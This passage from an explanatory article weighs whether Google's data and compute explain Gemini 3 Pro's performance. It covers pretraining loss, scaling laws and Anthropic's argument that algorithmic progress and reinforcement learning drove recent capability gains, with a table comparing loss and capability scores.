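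If Google's data gave it an edge, we would expect Gemini 3 Pro to do especially well on factual knowledge and video, and it roughly did. Its lead on AA-Omniscience outlasted most of its other leads, and it stayed slightly ahead of GPT-5.2 on learning from videos. These results are consistent with a data advantage but don't establish one, because a bigger model would also remember more facts, and Google could have chosen a better mix of public data.

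### Did Gemini 3 revive scaling?

Gemini 3 also affected an older argument about whether AI companies could keep improving their models by making them bigger. The argument concerned pretraining. Researchers measure its progress by the "loss", the average of

−log *p*

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a model that gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 on it, and one that gives it 80% has a loss of 0.22.

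By 2020, researchers had found that loss falls predictably as computation *C* grows, roughly in proportion to *C*^(−*b*). If *b* is 0.05, ten times as much computation lowers the loss by 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is 0.89. Companies took this as a reason to build ever larger models. But each further 11% reduction requires ten times as much computation as the last, and larger models also need more text. In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there was only one internet to learn from.

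On the day Google released Gemini 3, Oriol Vinyals, a technical leader of the Gemini project, rejected this view in a post on X. He wrote that the improvement from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 was as large as any his team had seen, and he attributed it to better pretraining and post-training. He added that he saw no sign of progress stalling.

Vinyals was promoting his own team's product, but Altman's October memo also praised Google's progress in pretraining. Together, their statements are good evidence that pretraining could still improve, but weaker evidence that the improvement came from scale. Google has not published the model's loss, and cleaner data or the new architecture could have improved pretraining with no increase in scale.

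The broader claim that AI progress had stalled was wrong even before Gemini 3. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index had been rising almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. But the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that bigger pretraining runs were still improving models.

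Better evidence on pretraining came a year later, from Google's competitors. Anthropic's loss had stayed at 0.279 for three models from June 2024 to February 2025. It then fell to 0.237 in Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 in an unreleased model from November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). METR estimated that since early 2026 OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times as fast as before. Vinyals was therefore right that pretraining had plenty of room to improve, although some observers were still asking Google to publish its own figures.

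### Shortages and better algorithms

Anthropic and OpenAI, both smaller than Google, released models of about the same quality as Gemini 3 Pro within four weeks of its release. This shows that a company didn't need Google's profits, products or user data to build a model that good. Scale may still have been important, because both companies had access to enormous computing power, much of it rented.

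Google also seems to have run short of computing power at times. Antigravity's overload error on launch day is weak evidence of this, but a year later Google was still removing older models to make room for a new one, which suggests that even Google has to ration its chips. It must divide them among research, its own products and cloud customers, so only part of its total capacity is available for Gemini.

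A more basic objection is that better methods can replace computing power. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released the company's loss figures in response to a similar disclosure by OpenAI. Kaplan had helped to discover the 2020 scaling laws, but he now argued that algorithmic progress had contributed most to the growth in models' abilities over the past few years. Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each.

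A simple way to see how the two can trade off is

effective computation = *C* × *A*

where *C* is the number of operations and *A* is how much the company gets out of each one, compared with some earlier method. A laboratory with a quarter of Google's computation can match its result if its methods are four times as efficient.

Kaplan's examples show that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without better pretraining. The last column gives scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the two companies measure loss on different data, so their losses can be compared only within each company.

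| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o after almost identical pretraining. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored below both o1 and o3. A company that improved only its pretraining could therefore have lost to one that worked on reinforcement learning.

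Anthropic competes with Google and spends far less, so it has some reason to play down the value of computing power. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) points out that Anthropic did not say which algorithms it used or how much each contributed. Anthropic's statement also applies only to "most" Claude models. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, another user argued that the statement is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ operations.

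Kaplan's figures cover Claude and GPT, not Gemini, but they make it risky to assume that Gemini 3 Pro was better because Google used more computation. The inference that the model must be very large relies on the same assumption. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories need it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning. Google's chips and money let its researchers try more ideas, but a competitor may still find the best one first.
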